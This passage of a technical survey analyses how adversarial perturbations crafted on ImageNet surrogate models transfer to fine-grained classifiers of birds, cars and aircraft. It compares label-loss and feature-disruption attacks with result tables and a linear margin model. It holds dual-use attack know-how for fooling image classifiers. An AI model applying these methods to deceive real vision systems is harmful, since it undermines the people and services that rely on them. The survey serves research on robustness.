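| Attack | ImageNet | Birds | Cars | Aircraft | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 55% | 9% | 7% | 10% | 16% |
| DIM | 88% | 28% | 23% | 25% | 29% |
| CDA | 91% | 39% | 43% | 33% | 42% |
| DR | 33% | 14% | 8% | 16% | 39% |
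| SSP | 83% | 52% | 72% | 82% | 83% |
| BIA | 91% | 75% | 90% | 91% | 94% |
| LTP | 92% | 77% | 95% | 94% | 97% |
| BIA with attention | 94% | 86% | 95% | 96% | 98% |

CDA and BIA use the same generator architecture, training images and surrogate, and differ mainly in the loss. Both score 91% on the ImageNet ResNet-50, but on the aircraft classifier CDA removes a third of the accuracy while BIA removes nine tenths.

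The tie at 91% could hide a real difference between the attacks, because neither has much accuracy left to remove. Both attacks are weaker against Inception-v3, another ImageNet network, where CDA removes 43% of the accuracy and BIA removes 49%. That six-point lead for BIA is much smaller than its lead of 36 to 59 points on the fine-grained ResNet-50s.

With the better surrogate, PGD's drop on ImageNet rises from 39% to 55%, but its drops on the fine-grained datasets stay between 7% and 10%. This strengthens the suspicion that part of the effect on those datasets is plain noise.

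VGG-19 is the exception that any account of the gap has to accommodate. It is nearly the same network as VGG-16, and Zhang and colleagues attack it at the same pooling layer. Combining their fine-grained results with the ImageNet results of Yang and colleagues gives these relative drops for ResNet-50 targets:

| Attack with VGG-19 | ImageNet | Birds | Cars | Aircraft | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
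| CDA | 67% | 32% | 38% | 36% | 53% |
| BIA | 66% | 44% | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| LTP | 71% | 51% | 60% | 65% | 83% |

Feature-disruption attacks can transfer to fine-grained targets almost intact, but not from every surrogate. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, BIA loses 40% of its effect, and on cars it is weaker than CDA. The bird, car and aircraft classifiers are the same as before, so they cannot explain the loss. Bad luck in training also seems unlikely. BIA leaves the car classifier with 66% accuracy from VGG-19 and 40% from VGG-16, while retraining with VGG-16 changed its scores on another car classifier by only a few points. There are no repeated runs for VGG-19. The attention variant recovers most of the loss, with drops of 69%, 63% and 81%.

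Averaged over all nine fine-grained targets, BIA still beats CDA with each of the four surrogates. The lead varies a great deal:

| Surrogate | Accuracy after CDA | Accuracy after BIA | BIA's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 69.9% | 51.1% | 18.9 |
| VGG-19 | 63.6% | 58.7% | 4.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 57.4% | 47.1% | 10.3 |
| DenseNet-169 | 61.9% | 29.2% | 32.7 |

One well-chosen surrogate works at least as well as several used together. Zhang and colleagues trained BIA against all four surrogates at once and tested it on the SENet154 targets, where it reduced accuracy to 29% on birds, 46% on cars and 37% on aircraft. BIA trained against DenseNet-169 alone reduced accuracy to 29%, 44% and 28%.

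### Other target networks and repeated tests

Of the fine-grained backbones, ResNet-50 is the one BIA fools most easily. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, BIA removes 58% to 69% of the accuracy of the three ResNet-50 targets, but only 25% to 39% for SENet154 and 24% to 49% for SE-ResNet101. On the SENet154 aircraft classifier, CDA is slightly stronger, leaving 58.3% accuracy where BIA leaves 60.3%, but this difference is well within the variation between training runs.

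These weaker results don't show a larger gap between domains, because Zhang and colleagues did not test an ImageNet SENet154 or SE-ResNet101, and BIA may be just as weak against those. But the results do mean that the finding that BIA keeps 96% of its effect against ResNet-50 shouldn't be generalized to all fine-grained classifiers.

Other researchers have reproduced the main numbers. For most attacks, the VGG-16 accuracies that Yang and colleagues report in *FACL-Attack* match the originals to the second decimal, so they probably come from the same generators or the same runs. But they also retrained BIA three times from scratch. Average accuracy on the nine fine-grained targets was 49.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, close to the published 51.1%.

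Results for GAP, an older generator trained with a label loss, vary more between papers. Yang and colleagues found that target models kept an average accuracy of 79.3% under GAP's attack, while *NAT* reports 69.8% on nearly the same targets. Each group trained its own GAP generators. GAP's effect on fine-grained targets is therefore uncertain by about ten points, but it is far weaker than BIA in both results.

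*NAT* also has the widest comparison of CDA and BIA, testing their released VGG-16 generators on 41 ImageNet models. Averaging its results over all 41 gives a fooling rate of 42% for CDA and 43% for BIA. On the nine fine-grained targets, however, CDA removes 22% of the accuracy and BIA removes 44%.

The fine-grained targets all descend from ResNet, but the ImageNet results give little support to the idea that BIA is simply better against ResNets. For the four ImageNet models in that test with ResNet in their name, the average fooling rates are 50% for CDA and 52% for BIA. So two attacks can perform almost equally on ImageNet while one is twice as damaging on other datasets.

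A change of architecture can also weaken an attack more than a change of dataset. In tests by Yang and colleagues, BIA with a VGG-16 surrogate removes only 16% of the accuracy of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that classifies ImageNet. The same attack removes about 60% of the accuracy of bird and car classifiers built on ResNet-50, a convolutional network like VGG-16.

### Small images with broad labels

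If fine labels made a target hard to attack, classifiers with broad labels should be easy to attack. Zhang and colleagues tested such classifiers on four datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain photographs 32 pixels wide in 10 and 100 everyday categories, STL-10 has photographs 96 pixels wide in 10 categories, and SVHN has images of house-number digits 32 pixels wide.

BIA with a DenseNet-169 surrogate lowers the average accuracy of the nine fine-grained targets from 90.85% to 29.23%, a relative drop of 68%. It lowers the average accuracy of the four small-image targets from 85.42% to 66.73%, a relative drop of 22%.

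The next table shows the relative drop in average accuracy for each of the three groups of targets. The ImageNet columns cover the five networks outside the surrogate's family, because attacks transfer unusually easily within a family.

| Attack | VGG-16: ImageNet | VGG-16: fine-grained | VGG-16: small images | DenseNet-169: ImageNet | DenseNet-169: fine-grained | DenseNet-169: small images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
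| PGD | 29% | 7% | 13% | 41% | 7% | 10% |
| DIM | 67% | 21% | 16% | 81% | 25% | 15% |
| CDA | 41% | 23% | 23% | 78% | 32% | 24% |
| DR | 11% | 5% | 19% | 32% | 11% | 15% |
| SSP | 50% | 27% | 21% | 76% | 46% | 17% |
| BIA | 55% | 44% | 30% | 81% | 68% | 22% |
| BIA with attention | 65% | 55% | 30% | 88% | 77% | 21% |

The strong attacks are much less effective on small-image targets than on fine-grained ones, and the differences between attacks are also smaller. With DenseNet-169, every attack removes between 10% and 24% of the accuracy on small images, compared with 7% to 77% on fine-grained targets. On small images, the feature-based generators lose most of their advantage, and CDA does slightly better than BIA.

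The weakest attacks, PGD and DR, show the opposite order, doing more damage to small-image targets than to fine-grained ones with both surrogates. Whether a bird classifier is harder to fool than a CIFAR classifier therefore depends on the attack.

The better surrogate also depends on the target dataset, so no single scale of attack strength holds across datasets. Replacing VGG-16 with DenseNet-169 raises BIA's effect from 44% to 68% on fine-grained targets but lowers it from 30% to 22% on small images.

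Averages hide large differences among the four small-image datasets. These are the relative drops for plain BIA:

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 39% | 70% | 10% | 6% |
| DenseNet-169 | 23% | 48% | 10% | 10% |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are the most useful pair to compare because their images are the same size and of a similar kind, but CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes. BIA does about twice as much damage on CIFAR-100, the reverse of what we would expect if finer labels protected a classifier. The comparison does not isolate the number of classes, because the CIFAR-100 model is also less accurate to begin with (74% against 94%), so more of its correct answers are probably borderline. Still, fine labels alone evidently don't make a model hard to attack. Small images and different input processing are more likely reasons for the resistance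 of CIFAR-10, STL-10 and SVHN.

### What differs besides the labels

The ResNet-50 comparison holds the architecture fixed, but the fine-grained targets differ from the ImageNet target in at least three ways besides their labels. They were trained with DCL, take larger input images and are more accurate before the attack. Any of these differences could make a classifier easier or harder to fool, whatever its classes are.

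These differences make the size of the gap uncertain for any single attack. PGD's fall from 39% to 8% may be partly due to DCL or the larger images. The difference between attacks is more certain, because every attack was tested on the same targets. If DCL made classifiers robust in general, BIA and LTP should also have become less effective. A confound can explain the whole pattern only if it weakens label-loss attacks but not feature-based generators.

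The change in image size could explain the gap for PGD and DIM, which have to run the surrogate on the target images. An ImageNet classifier may produce less useful gradients for an aircraft image that is twice its usual input width. This explanation is less convincing for CDA, because the image size changes in the same way for its generator as for BIA's.

An experiment in the opposite direction suggests that general difficulty plays some part. Zhang and colleagues trained generators on the 5,794 bird test photographs, with the DCL ResNet-50 bird classifier as the surrogate, and used them to attack the two other bird classifiers and the seven ImageNet models. CDA removed 26% of the bird classifiers' accuracy and 31% of the ImageNet models' accuracy. BIA removed 53% and 40%, respectively.

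A label-loss generator built on bird labels did slightly better against ImageNet models than against classifiers with those same bird labels, even though it had trained on the photographs it altered in the bird test. If unshared labels were the only obstacle, it should have done better against the bird classifiers. The DCL bird classifiers may be harder to fool with this kind of attack. Architecture may also contribute, because the ImageNet group includes a ResNet-50 like the surrogate, while the bird targets were SENet154 and SE-ResNet101.

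A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on birds in the ordinary way, with 224-pixel inputs, would remove two of the three confounds at once.

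## Class boundaries that the two models do not share

The most natural explanation for the weakness of label-loss attacks on fine-grained targets is that they push images across boundaries that only the surrogate has. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have ...*, state the idea briefly: the exact boundaries of the surrogate are irrelevant to the target. The full argument runs as follows:

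1. A label-loss attack follows the gradient of the surrogate's class scores, so it changes the image in whatever way moves it fastest out of its current ImageNet class.
2. The target's label depends on other comparisons, such as Boeing 737-300 against 737-400, which the surrogate never had to make.
3. The pixel changes that take an image out of "airliner" therefore have little in common with those that turn one 737 into another.
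4. Under a small budget, a perturbation that mostly goes in other directions moves the target's scores too little to change its answer.

The claims about what each model compares are true almost by construction, although an ImageNet model shares some boundaries with a bird classifier because 59 of its classes are birds. The other two claims need evidence, because the pixel changes that fool each model might overlap even if the labels don't, and the target's classes might be so close together that a badly aimed perturbation is enough to change its prediction.

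### A linear model of the target

Suppose the target gives image $x$ the label $y$, and let $k$ be a rival class. The margin $m(x)$ is the target's score for $y$ minus its score for $k$, and the label changes once the margin falls below zero. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the margin changes roughly linearly:

$$m(x+\delta) \approx m(x) + \delta^\top \nabla m(x).$$

Each pixel value can move by at most $\epsilon$. The attacker would do the most damage by moving every value the full $\epsilon$ against the sign of its gradient. This lowers the margin by $\epsilon\,\|\nabla m(x)\|_1$, where the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of all the gradient's entries. An attacker who cannot see the target's gradient achieves only a fraction $c$ of that maximum:

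$$c = \frac{-\,\delta^\top \nabla m(x)}{\epsilon\,\|\nabla m(x)\|_1}, \qquad \text{and the label flips when} \qquad c\,\epsilon\,\|\nabla m(x)\|_1 > m(x).$$

The fraction $c$ measures alignment. It is 1 for a perfectly aligned perturbation, 0 for one with no effect on the margin, and negative for one that makes the target more confident.

In a made-up example, a target with broad classes has a margin of 4, and the attack has a maximum effect of 10. If the surrogate has similar classes and $c = 0.5$, the attack lowers the margin by 5 and the label flips. A fine-grained target might have a margin of only 2 with the same maximum effect. If the surrogate's classes are different and $c = 0.15$, the attack lowers the margin by 1.5 and the label does not change.

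The fine-grained target is easier to flip in this example because it needs an alignment above only 0.2, while the broad target needs more than 0.4. With $c = 0.25$ on both, only the fine-grained label would flip. The attack fails on the fine-grained target only because alignment falls by more than the margin does. The argument therefore depends on whether the drop in alignment outweighs the drop in margin, which the labels alone don't determine.

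The two models' boundaries can also be related even when alignment is low. A 448 × 448 image has about 600,000 colour values. If the target's gradient is spread evenly over them, choosing $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random for each value typically gives a $c$ with a magnitude of about 0.0013. An alignment of 0.15 would be more than a hundred times that.

In the model, the margin and the maximum effect for a given image depend only on the target, so they are the same for every attack. With the same VGG-16 surrogate, Zhang and colleagues found that PGD removes 8% of the bird ResNet-50's accuracy and BIA removes 63%. The budget must therefore be large enough to fool the ResNet-50 on most of the birds it classifies correctly. Under the model's assumptions, PGD can only be failing on those birds because its perturbations point the wrong way. This doesn't prove that the labels are the cause,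 because overfitting to one network or the larger target images could also misdirect the perturbations.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived essentially this model for classifiers with two classes. Their budget limits the ordinary Euclidean length of the perturbation, and the target's loss then rises by

$$\Delta \ell = \epsilon \cdot \|\nabla \ell_t\|_2 \cdot \cos\big(\nabla \ell_s, \nabla \ell_t\big),$$

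where $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the losses of surrogate and target. The middle factor is the size of the target's gradient, and the cosine plays the role of $c$. With a limit on each pixel instead, the L1 norm replaces the Euclidean one. Their loss for two classes is simply the negative of the score for the right class, so a rise in loss is the same thing as a fall in margin.

The formula was tested on classifiers that tell handwritten eights from nines and on detectors of Android malware. For the digits, each target was trained on 5,900 images and each surrogate on another 5,900. When the surrogate's and target's gradients were better aligned, the perturbation was more similar to the one a direct attack would have produced, and it did more of the damage a direct attack would have done. Attacks built on simpler, more strongly regularised surrogates also transferred better on average.

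These tests support the formula, but they don't show that alignment is low between an ImageNet model and a bird model, because each surrogate had the same two classes as its target and training data from the same source. Demontis and colleagues also warn that gradient sizes are comparable only between models trained with the same learning algorithm. The example above therefore makes an assumption when it sets the maximum effect to 10 for both targets. The obvious experiment is to compute $c$ for the same photographs on an ImageNet ResNet-50 and a bird ResNet-50, but none of the studies discussed here reports it.

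### Similar classes should be easier to confuse

Fine-grained classes resemble each other, so a small change should turn one into another. In *Towards Robust Fine-grained Recognition by Maximal Separation of Discriminative Features*, Nakka and Salzmann (2020) argue that this similarity is a key reason attacks on fine-grained classifiers succeed. They attacked four photographs of black-footed albatrosses and examined which image regions determined the new label. One network, which weights regions with attention maps, misclassified all four birds as another species of albatross. It relies mainly on the beak to identify both species, and their beaks look alike, so the attack has little to change. A second network, ProtoPNet, compares regions with stored examples of each class. It sometimes matched the attacked image to a patch of background, such as water, that is common to many bird classes.

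They then measured accuracy under PGD on Stanford Cars. A direct attack uses the target's own gradients, so alignment is close to perfect, at least at the start. They also transferred perturbations from two substitute networks with their own classification layers, presumably trained on the same cars. The accuracies below (in %) are for the attention network with three different backbones.

| PGD attack | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-34 |
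|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.5 |
| direct, $\epsilon = 2$ | 28.8 | 23.8 | 16.3 |
| direct, $\epsilon = 8$ | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| from a VGG-16, $\epsilon = 8$ | 12.5 | 20.7 | 50.8 |
| from a DenseNet-121, $\epsilon = 8$ | 82.5 | 82.8 | 76.6 |

Changing each colour value by 2, a fifth of the usual budget, removes more than two thirds of the accuracy, so fine-grained classifiers have no general resistance to small perturbations. But ordinary ImageNet classifiers also lose most of their accuracy under direct attack, and Nakka and Salzmann didn't test any classifier with broad classes, so their results don't show that fine-grained ones are more vulnerable.

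The last two rows concern transfer, and they fit poorly with the boundary argument. The DenseNet-121 perturbations reduce the VGG-16 car classifier's accuracy by only 10%, although both models have the same car classes. PGD from an ImageNet surrogate reduces a car classifier's accuracy by about 7%. Sharing classes is evidently not enough for PGD to transfer.

Training the substitute on the target's classes does seem to help. The VGG-16 substitute removes 44% of the ResNet-34 car classifier's accuracy, compared with 7% when Zhang and colleagues used an ImageNet VGG-16 to attack a ResNet-50 car classifier with a slightly larger budget. The two studies differ in the target's training, the image size and the number of attack steps, and the VGG-16 substitute and its ResNet-34 target probably also had the same training images. A sixfold difference is still hard to attribute to these details alone,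 and it is about the strongest evidence from cars for the boundary argument.

Nakka and Salzmann also trained networks to keep the distinctive features of different classes far apart. With a VGG-16 backbone, this raised accuracy on cars under the stronger direct attack from 6.9% to 21.7%, which supports their view that closeness between classes makes direct attacks easier. Accuracy against the DenseNet-121 perturbations hardly changed, going from 82.5% to 82.2%. The share of accuracy lost fell from 10% to 7%, but only because the new network is less accurate on unattacked images. The wider margins helped considerably against the direct attack, but the DenseNet-121 perturbations did little damage even without them.

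In *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes*, Gulshad, Akata and colleagues (2019) report results for both fine-grained and broad classes. They fine-tuned one ResNet-152 on the 200 bird species of CUB-200-2011 and another on Animals with Attributes, a dataset of 50 kinds of animal, and attacked each model directly with an iterative method close to PGD. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, which is about 2.6 on the 0 to 255 scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1, accuracy fell from 81% to 31% on birds and from 93.5% to 70.5% on animals, relative drops of 62% and 25%. The larger drop on birds is consistent with similar classes being easier to confuse, but the bird dataset also has four times as many classes and a quarter as many training images, and its classifier was less accurate before the attack.

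Gulshad and colleagues were mainly interested in attributes, such as "red belly" or "blue head". They trained a second classifier that predicts attributes from the ResNet's features and then picks the class whose listed attributes are closest to the prediction. On birds, the attack that lowered the ordinary classifier's accuracy by 50 points lowered this one's by only about 20. On animals, both lost about 20 points. They explain that bird species share many attributes, so many must change before a different class becomes the closest.

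They also compared how far an attack moved the predicted attributes with how far apart the right and wrong classes are. For animals, the attributes moved only part of the way towards the wrong class. For birds, the two distances were about the same. From this they conclude that the attributes of fine-grained classes must change significantly. The finding concerns movement relative to the gap between classes, so similar classes can still need only a small push. The gap between similar birds is small, and crossing all of it can take less movement than crossing half of a large one. The distances cannot be compared directly between the two datasets because the bird dataset lists 312 attributes and the animal dataset lists 85.

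Neither experiment tests transfer between separately trained networks. The attribute classifier comes closest, because the attack was computed without it. It uses the same attacked features but a different rule for turning them into a class. On birds, most of the damage disappeared under the attribute rule. This is consistent with the idea that label-loss perturbations are tuned to particular class boundaries, and that this tuning matters more when classes are close. But the attribute rule may be more stable under any attack.

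In *Zero-Shot Attribute Attacks on Fine-Grained Recognition Models*, Shafiee and Elhamifar argue against universal perturbations, which add one fixed pattern to every image, on the grounds that an attack must capture the small distinctions between fine-grained classes to work. They learned a separate pattern for each attribute and combined these according to the bird's class. When the budget limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation, their attack fooled one bird model on 96% of images from species seen in training, while a universal pattern from the GAP generator fooled it on only 27%. When the budget limited the change to each pixel value to 0.06 (about 15 out of 255), the rates were 98% and 89%. So under the kind of budget used in transfer studies, an attack can do very well without any information about how one bird species differs from another. They trained both attacks on the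 bird model itself, so this result also concerns direct vulnerability rather than transfer.

### Attacks between models with no classes in common

Inkawhich and colleagues tested the boundary argument more directly, with surrogates and targets that share no classes. They grouped 150 ImageNet classes into 30 broad ones, such as "bird", "big cat" and "small vehicle", and gave 15 to the surrogates and the other 15 to the targets. In the first test, they split up related groups, giving small vehicles to the surrogates and large vehicles to the targets. In the second, they mostly kept related groups together, so the two halves have less in common. In a third, they transferred attacks from ImageNet models to models trained on Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene.

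Inkawhich and colleagues use targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label. The surrogate has no output for that label, so the attacker needs a proxy, a source class that the target tends to confuse with the desired one. To find proxies, they ran unmodified source images through the target and recorded its predictions. The target labelled many small vehicles "large vehicle", for example, so an attacker who wants "large vehicle" can aim for "small vehicle" on the surrogate. This requires some queries to the target, which the strict cross-domain setting forbids.

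They compared two ways of aiming for the proxy. The label-loss attack, TMIM, raises the surrogate's probability for the proxy class, using momentum as DIM does. The other, the Feature Distribution Attack (FDA), first trains small auxiliary models that estimate, from the surrogate's intermediate features, whether an image belongs to the proxy class. It then raises this estimate at several layers and also moves the features away from their original values. Both use a budget of 16 and start from images that the target gets right. These are averages over all the pairs of desired class and proxy (in %):

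| Transfer | TMIM: any error | TMIM: desired label | FDA: any error | FDA: desired label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet halves, related classes | 27 | 7 | 63 | 33 |
| ImageNet halves, less in common | 27 | 5 | 54 | 21 |
| ImageNet to Places365 | 58 | 3 | 86 | 33 |

The feature-based attack, FDA, reaches the desired label four to thirteen times as often as TMIM. With small vehicles as the proxy for large vehicles, FDA succeeds 65% of the time and TMIM 6%. Attacking features clearly works better when the classes differ. But FDA does use the surrogate's class labels, since its auxiliary models have to recognise the proxy class. Its advantage must come from attacking intermediate features instead of the final boundaries, and evidently doesn't require ignoring labels altogether.

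Eight of the twenty Places365 pairs use a class that both datasets contain, such as "carousel" or "volcano". TMIM reaches the desired label 3.1% of the time for these eight and 2.3% for the other twelve, which suggests that missing classes are not the main reason it fails. FDA gains far more from a shared class, reaching the desired label 44% of the time with one and 26% without.

The boundaries of a shared class can still differ between the two models, since a Places365 model has to separate carousels from 364 other scenes, most of which ImageNet lacks. Still, the result suggests that TMIM transfers poorly less because of the surrogate's list of classes than because the attack fits the surrogate's final layer so closely. Targeted label-loss attacks may also transfer badly everywhere. Inkawhich and colleagues ran no control in which a surrogate had exactly the target's classes.

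The column for any error is closer to the untargeted attacks on birds, cars and aircraft, and its error rates are higher when the target has finer labels. TMIM causes errors on 27% of images when the target has 15 broad classes and on 58% when it has 365 scene classes. The surrogates, images and targets also differ between the two cases, but a label-loss attack can evidently cause many errors in a model with hundreds of unfamiliar classes, at least with this larger budget.

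### The relativistic loss of CDA

CDA attacks class scores and yet keeps about 40% of its effect on fine-grained targets, twice as much as PGD. Its inventors designed the loss with unfamiliar domains in mind. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, start from the usual cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the surrogate's scores for the altered image. They replace those scores with the change from the clean image. Write $a_k$ for the surrogate's score for class $k$ on the clean image and $a'_k$ for the score on the altered one. The generator learns to maximise

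$$\mathcal{L}_{rel} = -\log \frac{e^{\,a'_y - a_y}}{\sum_k e^{\,a'_k - a_k}},$$

where $y$ is the class that the surrogate predicts for the clean image. They call this loss relativistic.

The two losses have different gradients. The derivative of the ordinary loss with respect to $a'_i$ is $p'_i - [i=y]$, where $p'_i$ is the surrogate's probability for class $i$ on the altered image and $[i=y]$ is 1 for the predicted class and 0 otherwise. The relativistic loss replaces $p'_i$ with $r_i$, the same kind of probability computed from the changes in score.

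At the start of an attack on an image that the surrogate classifies with 99% confidence, the ordinary derivative for the predicted class is $0.99 - 1 = -0.01$, which provides almost no signal. The relativistic derivative is $-0.999$, because the scores have not changed yet and every $r_i$ is therefore 1/1,000.

The formulas also imply that the two losses push the perturbation in different directions. The ordinary loss raises the scores of rival classes in proportion to their current probability, so it pushes the image towards the nearest class boundary. The relativistic loss begins by raising all 999 rivals equally, and only later favours those whose scores have risen most. That should make the perturbation depend less on which ImageNet class is nearest. Naseer and colleagues say that the generator learns a "contrastive" signal that doesn't depend on the kind of image. *A Survey on Transferability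 of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) says only that the loss is believed to have this effect.

CDA's loss still depends on the source labels, because both $y$ and the sum over $k$ refer to the surrogate's own classes. A change in the image therefore affects the loss only if it shifts ImageNet scores relative to one another. The loss would not reward a perturbation that blurred everything separating a 737-300 from a 737-400 but left the 1,000 scores unchanged. BIA's loss would reward the same perturbation for any change it caused in the direction of the features at the chosen layer. CDA needs no label when it attacks a new photograph, but it has learned to disturb whatever ImageNet classes depend on.

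Most of the evidence for the relativistic loss comes from models that have the same classes. With a ResNet-152 surrogate, it raised the fooling rate on four other ImageNet networks by 7 to 9 percentage points, for example from 66% to 75% on DenseNet-121. Naseer and colleagues also split ImageNet into two halves of 500 classes each and trained a VGG-16 and a ResNet-50 from scratch on each half. The relativistic loss again beat the ordinary one when the classes were unfamiliar. This shows that the loss helps when the classes change, but not how much the change weakens the attack.

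The benefit of the relativistic loss on fine-grained targets is uncertain. GAP also trains a generator, but with the ordinary loss. Its two published results on these targets differ, and the stronger one matches CDA's. The relativistic loss may therefore add anywhere from zero to about nine points, and training a generator may account for much of CDA's lead over PGD.

The chest X-ray experiment with CDA is the most extreme case of unshared classes. Its surrogate, ChexNet, is a DenseNet-121 trained to diagnose pneumonia. Naseer and colleagues used it to train a generator on pictures of paintings, and trained another on the same pictures with an ImageNet ResNet-152. Both attacked ImageNet classifiers at a budget of 10, with these fooling rates:

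| Perturbation | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 24% | 17% |
| CDA with the pneumonia classifier | 47% | 29% |
| CDA with an ImageNet classifier | 86% | 75% |

Perturbations made with ChexNet, the pneumonia classifier, work better than noise, so some of the features it learned also matter for ImageNet. But they work much worse than perturbations made with the ImageNet surrogate, even against a target with ChexNet's architecture. The boundary argument predicts this, but the same result would be expected if medical training had changed the surrogate's features, since ChexNet differs from an ImageNet model throughout, not only in its last layer.

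### Aiming at a class the surrogate lacks

Unshared classes make targeted attacks hardest, where the attacker wants the model to predict a particular wrong class, such as classifying every aircraft as a Boeing 737-400. The targeted version of CDA adds a term that raises the surrogate's score for the desired class, but an ImageNet classifier has no score for the 737-400.

Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, get round this by specifying the desired class with a picture. Their Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Attack (CD-MTA) uses a generator with two inputs, the photograph to alter and an example of the class to imitate. One encoder processes both. The generator then inserts the example's features into those of the photograph, keeping their positions in the image, and decodes the result into a perturbation. Training minimises

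$$\mathcal{L} = 10\,\big[1 - \cos\big(f_s^L(x'),\, f_s^L(x_t)\big)\big] + \big[1 - \cos\big(E(x'),\, E(x_t)\big)\big],$$

where $x'$ is the altered photograph, $x_t$ the example, $f_s^L$ the surrogate's features at one intermediate layer and $E$ the generator's own encoder. The first term is BIA's loss turned round, so that it pulls the features towards those of the example. The second term asks that the generator's encoder, too, find the example's content in the altered picture. No class label appears in either term.

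Gonçalves and colleagues trained the generator on 200 ImageNet classes with a perturbation budget of 16. They tested it on bird, aircraft and car classifiers with the usual three backbones, using each class in turn as the desired one. The next table gives the share of altered images that received the desired label, averaged over the backbones. CGNC and GAKer are earlier attacks that can aim at many classes with one generator. CGNC describes the desired class with text, while GAKer uses an example image.

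| Attack and surrogate | Birds | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD-MTA, VGG-19 | 7.6% | 9.4% | 8.7% |
| CD-MTA, ResNet-50 | 9.4% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| CD-MTA, DenseNet-121 | 12.0% | 16.5% | 15.6% |
| CGNC, DenseNet-121 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| GAKer, DenseNet-121 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| picking a class at random | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Success rates for single targets range from 5.9% to 12.8% on birds, 5.3% to 21.1% on aircraft and 4.8% to 18.7% on cars. An attacker can therefore steer a classifier towards a class that the surrogate was never trained to recognise, at 9 to 30 times the rate expected by chance, while the earlier attacks barely differ from chance. The attack still fails at least 78.9% of the time, even with a perturbation budget well above the usual 10.

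CD-MTA is much stronger on ImageNet than on the fine-grained datasets. With the DenseNet-121 surrogate, it makes an ImageNet ResNet-50 predict the desired class 44% of the time, even though the generator never trained on any of the 800 classes in that test. The rates for the fine-grained ResNet-50s are 13% on birds, 16% on aircraft and 12% on cars. Removing labels from the loss thus leaves a gap for targeted attacks, though it nearly eliminates the one for untargeted attacks. The surrogate had trained on the 800 ImageNet classes, so its features already separated them, but nothing in ImageNet training required those features to separate the 737-300 from the 737-400. A targeted attack on an aircraft model has to control the details that define a particular variant, whereas an untargeted attack only has to damage features that the two models share.

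A further test shows that label-based training biases an attack toward the classes it was trained on. Gonçalves and colleagues aimed each attack only at the 800 unseen ImageNet classes and counted how many errors fell in the 200 training classes. With random noise, about 20% did, which matches the training classes' share of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The figure was about 30% for CGNC and GAKer, and roughly the same as noise for CD-MTA.

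Gonçalves and colleagues also say that earlier research on targeted cross-domain attacks involved data leakage, because it trained the generator on images from one dataset but computed the loss with a classifier trained on the supposedly unknown target dataset. The targeted form of CDA needs that dataset's labels for its cross-entropy loss. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) describes an attack called TTP, which matches the distribution of the altered images' features to that of the desired class. According to Gonçalves and colleagues, both TTP and CGNC use all the images of the unknown dataset to learn what its classes look like.

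The charge is fair if "cross-domain" means that the attacker has none of the target's training data, as it does in the tests on birds, cars and aircraft. But the dispute is partly about the word, because TTP uses "source domain" for the images that the generator alters. In that sense, a generator can cross from paintings to photographs even if its surrogate was trained on the target's classes. CD-MTA also needs some target information, since the attacker must supply an example of the desired class at the time of the attack, though a photograph from the web would do for a bird or an aircraft. The leak does not affect the untargeted CDA results on fine-grained datasets, because Zhang and colleagues trained that generator using only ImageNet pictures and an ImageNet classifier.

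## Which layers' features carry over between domains

Most attacks designed to work without shared class boundaries target the surrogate's early and middle layers, where its features are more likely to overlap with the target model's. An ImageNet classifier detects edges, colours and textures before it recognises an airliner, and an aircraft classifier presumably detects many of the same edges and textures before it identifies the variant.

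### From general to specific features

The idea goes back to Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), who split ImageNet's classes at random into halves A and B in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first $n$ layers of network A, froze them, and trained new upper layers to classify the images in B. If the combined network matched the 62.5% accuracy of a network trained entirely on B, the copied features were general enough to work for both halves.

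Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly in this test. Accuracy fell slightly with layer 3 and more with layers 4 to 7. But some of this loss also appeared in a control, where the copied layers came from network B itself. Neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during the original training, and the new upper layers couldn't relearn that fit. Yosinski and colleagues attribute most of the loss at layers 3 to 5 to this effect, and most of the loss at layers 6 and 7 to features that are specific to the original classes.

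The middle layers therefore look more promising for attacks than the raw accuracies suggest, because an attacker never cuts a network in two, so the lost fit between layers shouldn't matter. Features also transferred less well when one half of the data contained man-made objects and the other half natural ones, so we expect even middle layers to share less with a more distant dataset.

The experiment shows that a new classifier can use copied features. But an attack transfers only if the perturbation that disrupts the surrogate's features also disrupts those of the target, which has its own weights. Nakka and Salzmann's *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* compared separately trained networks by visualising what individual filters respond to. Filters near the input responded to colours and edges, those in the middle to textures, and those near the output to parts of objects.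 The textures looked alike across architectures.

Nakka and Salzmann compared five layers of VGG-16 with five of DenseNet-121 on 500 ImageNet images. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when the same images are similar to each other in both layers and reaches 1 for a perfect match. The middle layers matched best, at 0.75 and 0.79, while the deepest VGG-16 layer scored no higher than 0.58 with any DenseNet-121 layer. The pattern was much weaker for ResNet-152, with best matches between 0.69 and 0.83 at every depth. All three networks were trained on ImageNet, so these figures reflect differences in architecture and don't measure how similar an ImageNet network is to a bird classifier.

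### Four losses on features

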